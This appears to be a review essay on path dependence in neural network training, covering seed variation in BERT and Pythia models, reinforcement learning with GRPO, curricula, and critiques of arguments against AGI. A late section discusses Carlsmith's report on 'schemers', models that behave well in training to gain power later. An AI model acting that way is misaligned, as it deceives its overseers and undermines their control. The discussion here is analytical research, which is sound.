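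Networks that make similar predictions can also differ in how efficiently they are organised internally. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Both kinds of training reached similar losses and produced the same features. In one physics task, the network learned to calculate the energy of a simulated magnet from a snapshot (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, *Same features, different encodings*). But in one regime of ordinary training, Manning-Coe and colleagues could compress the network to a twenty-fifth of its size, five times as much compression as grokking allowed.

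## Language models: repeated pretraining and reinforcement learning

Like image classifiers, language models trained from different seeds behave similarly on familiar kinds of input, but two runs with the same test score can behave very differently on unfamiliar sentences.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small output layer on top of BERT.

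On new examples from MNLI, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the models on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This would wrongly mean that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, while guessing would give 50%.

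Sampling error can't explain such a range, since its standard deviation would be at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences. The runs were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS, so most of the variation came from this one shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to a network with weak biases.

Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that handled these sentences relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. Loss barriers can therefore separate networks that solve a task in different ways, even when their ordinary test scores are the same.

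Differences in test scores can also exaggerate the effect of the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated variation in error over the whole population of examples was only 0.21 points, so most of the spread came from the particular test set. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread came from real differences in quality between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likewise found that variance between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

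Variation between seeds can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which the distribution of performance across seeds has two peaks. Suppose that each run either learns a task and scores 90%, or fails and scores 10%, and that the chance of learning is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. But with one run per size, the most likely scores are 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly at the third size.

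### Fifty pretraining runs

The BERT runs shared their pretrained weights, but in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied the seed from the start of pretraining. They trained 45 language models on the same 300 billion tokens of English text and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and which documents went into each batch.

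At each size, nearly all seeds reached similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. With four equally common answers, $p_e$ is 25%, so two models would agree on about 62% of questions.

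The timing of learning was also similar across runs. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000 for models of all sizes, and the amount of grammatical information in their internal vectors mostly levelled off around step 10,000. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that small language models trained from different seeds also share much of their large-scale internal structure.

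Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were exceptions, with loss spikes during training and much lower final accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the output probabilities of these two models were also unusually far from those of the others. None of the 40 runs with smaller models failed in this way, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often large ones do. The 95% confidence interval for their failure rate is about 3% to 56%.

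Van der Wal and colleagues tested how early such failures can be detected by assigning each saved model to one of five states, based on statistics of its weights. The two failing runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell. For the 410-million-parameter models, the number of times a run visited each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy. But the regression had four free predictors for only ten runs, so even random predictors would be expected to explain about 44%. Reliable prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

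*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the same models to measure how far apart models trained with different seeds are throughout training, using the average KL divergence between two models' next-token predictions.

| Training steps | What the models have learned | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost nothing, so all tokens are about equally likely | nearly constant |
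| 16 to 256 | how common each token is | falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | first uses of context | rises sharply |
| after 2,000 | further uses of context | falls slowly in the larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models improved while becoming less alike. This is possible because two models that predict from token frequencies alone make the same predictions in every context, and their predictions diverge when each learns to use a different part of the context first. The larger models later became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The five seeds in this analysis included one of the two failing runs, which may have made the largest models look less similar than they usually are.

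Runs with different seeds differed least on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. So different runs learn much the same things where the data provide many examples, and diverge where examples are few. Finished language models may also keep fingerprints of their training seed; Das and colleagues cite a study that found them.

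Current language models have far more than 410 million parameters, and pretraining them repeatedly would be extremely expensive. The trend towards greater agreement in larger models is encouraging, but the HANS results show that agreement on ordinary text doesn't guarantee agreement on unusual sentences.

### Reinforcement learning needs a first success

After pretraining, developers often continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In ordinary training, the starting weights determine where the path begins, and the dataset is fixed separately. In reinforcement learning, the starting weights also determine which solutions the model produces, and therefore what it can learn from.

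Suppose the pretrained model solves a problem with probability one in a million. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

The model needs about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Until its first success, the checker rejects every attempt, and the model gets no information about which attempts were closer to correct.

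GRPO, a widely used algorithm, shows what happens in that case. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and gives solution $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If one of eight solutions earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one gets a weight of about 2.65 and each of the others about $-0.38$. If all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The problem then contributes nothing to the update. At one success in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 provides any signal.

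Unlimited sampling would still leave a slow start. Let a single parameter $\theta$ determine the probability of success, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. Gradient flow on the exact expected reward gives $dp/dt = p^2(1-p)^2$. If someone instead supplies a correct solution and trains the model to imitate it by maximising $\ln p$, the equation becomes $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$. The missing factor of $p$ makes an enormous difference:

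| Initial probability of success | Time to reach 50% from rewards | Time to reach 50% by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3 |
| 1% | 108 | 6 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 15 |

A real model has many parameters, and learning to solve one problem can make it more likely to solve another. Much of the dispute about reinforcement learning is over how far this transfer can reach.

### Whether the base model sets the limit

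In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared pretrained or instruction-tuned models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

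In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. On 821 further problems from the same collection, the results in per cent were:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

If training concentrates a model's attempts on fewer approaches, it can raise the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lower its chance of solving it at least once in 256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Averaged over the two problems, its chance of success is 10.5% with one attempt and about 96% with 256. If training raises A to 90% and reduces B to zero, the averages become 45% and 50%.

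Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve at all. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those 20. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model. They argue that pretraining makes exploration possible because the model's first attempts are sensible, but also limits exploration because attempts that differ greatly from familiar text usually fail.

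With this many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that seemed easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. Of the six such problems that the base model solved and that they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. But validity is hard to judge. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. The programming results are better evidence, since a wrong program rarely passes every test.

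The training budget also limits the conclusion. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts each, so 450 steps gave each training problem about 230 attempts. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts would have had a 21% chance of producing any reward. Training was therefore unlikely to discover solutions that the base model misses in 256 attempts, except through transfer from other problems.

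Reinforcement learning sometimes widened coverage. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on a test of 821 problems, allowing 256 attempts at each problem. Models trained with three of the algorithms solved slightly more problems than the base model. On MATH500, an easier test, all six did better than the base model.

In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The calculation above would suggest this result, because imitation provides a strong gradient even for solutions that the model would almost never produce itself.

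### Tasks that start at zero

One reply was that the training had been too short. The ProRL project reported in 2025 that much longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems that models could solve. Other researchers changed the rewards or the training problems, and started with tasks that the base model never solved in the attempts they sampled.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks on which no sampled program passed all the tests. Training first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. If one program passes two of ten tests and another passes three, their rewards differ, which gives GRPO a learning signal. Training then switched to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded, and then the success rate rose suddenly, for a final improvement of nearly 100 percentage points. This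 is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning can never go beyond what the base model already solves, though it depended on a checker that could give partial credit.

More detailed rewards aren't always enough. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task in which the model has to find a path through a graph. They tried methods with more frequent rewards, incentives for varied attempts, and better ways of crediting individual steps. None worked if the base model never produced a correct answer. Training succeeded when they added easier graphs to the training set, without changing the algorithm.

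The sudden rise after a long plateau also has a theoretical explanation. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training on a mixture of shorter and longer tasks produces this pattern for each new length. The one-parameter model produces it too. If the success probability starts at 0.1%, reaching 1% takes almost 90% of the time needed to reach 50%.

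In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined a curriculum with a few worked solutions. They sampled up to 256 of the model's attempts at each problem to measure how hard it was, then selected ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten just beyond its ability. The model trained on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems before reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the procedure three times.

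Across five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem counts for 3.3 points, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the curriculum.

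These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues more than the paper titles suggest. Both groups find that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little when the model is allowed many attempts. The methods that work either provide a signal before the first complete success or move the model to a starting point from which successes occur.

### What path dependence would imply

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, ask how path-dependent training is because they want to predict how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can change how the model generalises, so developers who follow slightly different procedures could get very different models. To predict the result, researchers have to follow training stage by stage and ask what each stage makes easier to learn next. Early structures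 would also persist, so early tests should be informative and early interventions should have lasting effects.

When path dependence is low, many training paths lead to the same kind of model. One can then compare the possible final models, for example by their simplicity, and ignore the order in which the network learned things. Different developers should get similar results, but the effects of early interventions would probably not last.

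Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory that compares end points in this way. With $n$ examples, a Bayesian posterior favours regions of parameter space with a low value of

$$n\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, wrong one, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 5. The formula then favours the wrong solution until there are about 4,200 examples. So a dataset can identify the right rule and still be too small to make it the preferred one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that SGD doesn't necessarily find the solutions that the posterior prefers, and the experiments of Peleg and Hein on small image datasets give a further reason for caution.

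The seed studies suggest that some properties of a model are more path-dependent than others. Path dependence is low for average accuracy in most of the PolyPythias runs, but high for BERT's handling of swapped subjects and objects. A model could therefore have a reproducible benchmark score but respond unpredictably in unusual situations, which matter most for safety.

High path dependence also doesn't guarantee that early tests are informative. Whether a 410-million-parameter model failed depended on its seed, but its sequence of states didn't reliably predict the outcome until more than four fifths of the way through training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a test 400 steps into the second phase would have found almost no ability at a task that the model later mastered. Early tests work better once the relevant difference has settled. In the image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues, copies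 that were split after a few per cent of training stayed linearly connected, at least on the smaller datasets.

Sensitivity to early changes is also not enough to steer the result of training. Changing one weight at the start can send an image classifier to a different region of parameter space, but nobody knows in advance which mistakes it will make there. Using path dependence requires knowing which early change leads to which result.

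Pre-pretraining tests this directly. It trains a language model briefly on artificial data, such as strings of nested brackets, before ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated each setup three times and found that the same setup could help in one run and harm in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found more stable effects in a 3-billion-parameter model. In every category of practical tasks, the effect had the same direction for all three seeds. Three seeds would agree by chance a quarter of the time, but two of the tests also showed large gains with every seed. On a grammar test, where one might most have expected a benefit, the effect ranged from $-0.3$ to $+0.9$ points, so there was no consistent gain.

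The curricula for multiplication and the partial rewards for programming are stronger evidence that early training can change the result. In both cases, the researchers knew what the model was missing and could supply it.

### Whether training finds a way

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that the path does not matter. The report is about what he calls schemers, models that would behave well during training in order to gain power later. SGD might favour schemers because they can have simpler goals, or disfavour them because they need extra reasoning. If SGD can always "find a way" to whatever it favours, perhaps because a high-dimensional space offers so many routes, then enough training will lead there from any starting point.

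That condition often fails in small networks. Gradient flow never gives the trapped neuron the correct sign, and it never fits Boursier and Flammarion's three points, however wide the network is. Extra dimensions do help in other cases, such as image classification, where curves of nearly constant loss connect many networks trained from different starting points. But a constant loss doesn't push gradient descent along the curve, so moving along it requires some other pressure that favours one end.

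In the model $f(x) = uvx$, weight decay gradually removes the starting point's influence on where training ends. This happens because weight decay keeps changing the parameters after the model fits the data, and no barrier separates the solutions. Removing other differences between models may take far longer than any training run.

Carlsmith raises the objection that SGD can reach a distant solution only through small changes that each increase the reward. He discusses an example from Evan Hubinger in which a model's goal changes from getting gold coins within one training episode to getting them over all time. Dropping the time limit can be described in one step, but the gradient favours it only if a slightly longer time horizon already brings slightly more reward. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection to stories in which SGD creates such a goal because scheming increases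 reward, but he can't rule out a gradual route.

The objection is serious for parity, where a nearly correct guess brings no gain, but staircase functions show that intermediate gains can remove the difficulty. It is unknown whether an advanced model's goals are more like parity or staircase functions, and none of these experiments measured such goals. Carlsmith therefore identifies a real possibility, but the high dimension of parameter space alone is weak evidence that SGD can always reach the kind of model it favours.

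### From a missing guarantee to impossibility

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. As part of their argument, they point out that the universal approximation theorem shows that a suitable network exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and that the theorem assumes a fixed, stable function on a bounded region. Both points are correct, and they refute the claim that the theorem alone proves that machines can become intelligent. But the theorem doesn't show that training will fail, either.

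Landgrebe and Smith rely on non-ergodicity to get from there to impossibility. A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single history equals the average over all possible histories. They argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so future data will differ from the training data and low training error guarantees nothing about future performance.

Learning is still possible when a process is non-ergodic. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, then tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because the share of heads is 0 or 1 in any single history but averages one half over all histories. We can still predict every later toss after seeing the first.

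Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across players grows by 5% per round, while a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5%. A learner could estimate both factors from past rounds and find that staking a quarter of one's wealth each time gives typical growth of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, whose behaviour lacks such regularity. They may be right, but then learning is hard because of that irregularity, and how much of it a model can handle is an empirical question.

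They also believe that the human brain is a purely physical system and can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So at least one physical system has the ability they deny to machines. They answer that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of the whole brain. This would rule out copying a brain, but a machine could have similar abilities while working differently, just as the bred and trained skull networks draw the same picture with different internal organisation.

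Landgrebe and Smith also expect that models won't cope with token sequences absent from their training material, which is easier to test. In the long-arithmetic tests described in *Sketchpad*, the strongest model solved nearly every problem, with factors of up to 20 digits. There are nearly $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so hardly any of them can have appeared in training. GPT-5 also wrote correct programs for the parity of ten randomly chosen bits out of 100, which allows about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ subsets. Read literally, the prediction is therefore false. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these are new examples of familiar rules, and that open-ended situations are harder. The arithmetic results don't settle that broader claim.

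Landgrebe and Smith's evidence from benchmarks is mixed. They cite OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, and signs that models had seen some solutions during training. Prior exposure inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests also rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith also contrast scores above 70% on this benchmark with about 23% on a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, though they acknowledge that its problems are deliberately longer and harder. The 23% also dates from SWE-bench Pro's release in 2025, so it doesn't show what models could do in October 2026.

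Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks don't show that an ability is absent, and that models still achieve measurable results on tests designed to resist contamination. Their argument for impossibility therefore depends on the premise that nobody can build adequate models of complex systems. The approximation theorem provides no evidence for or against that premise.
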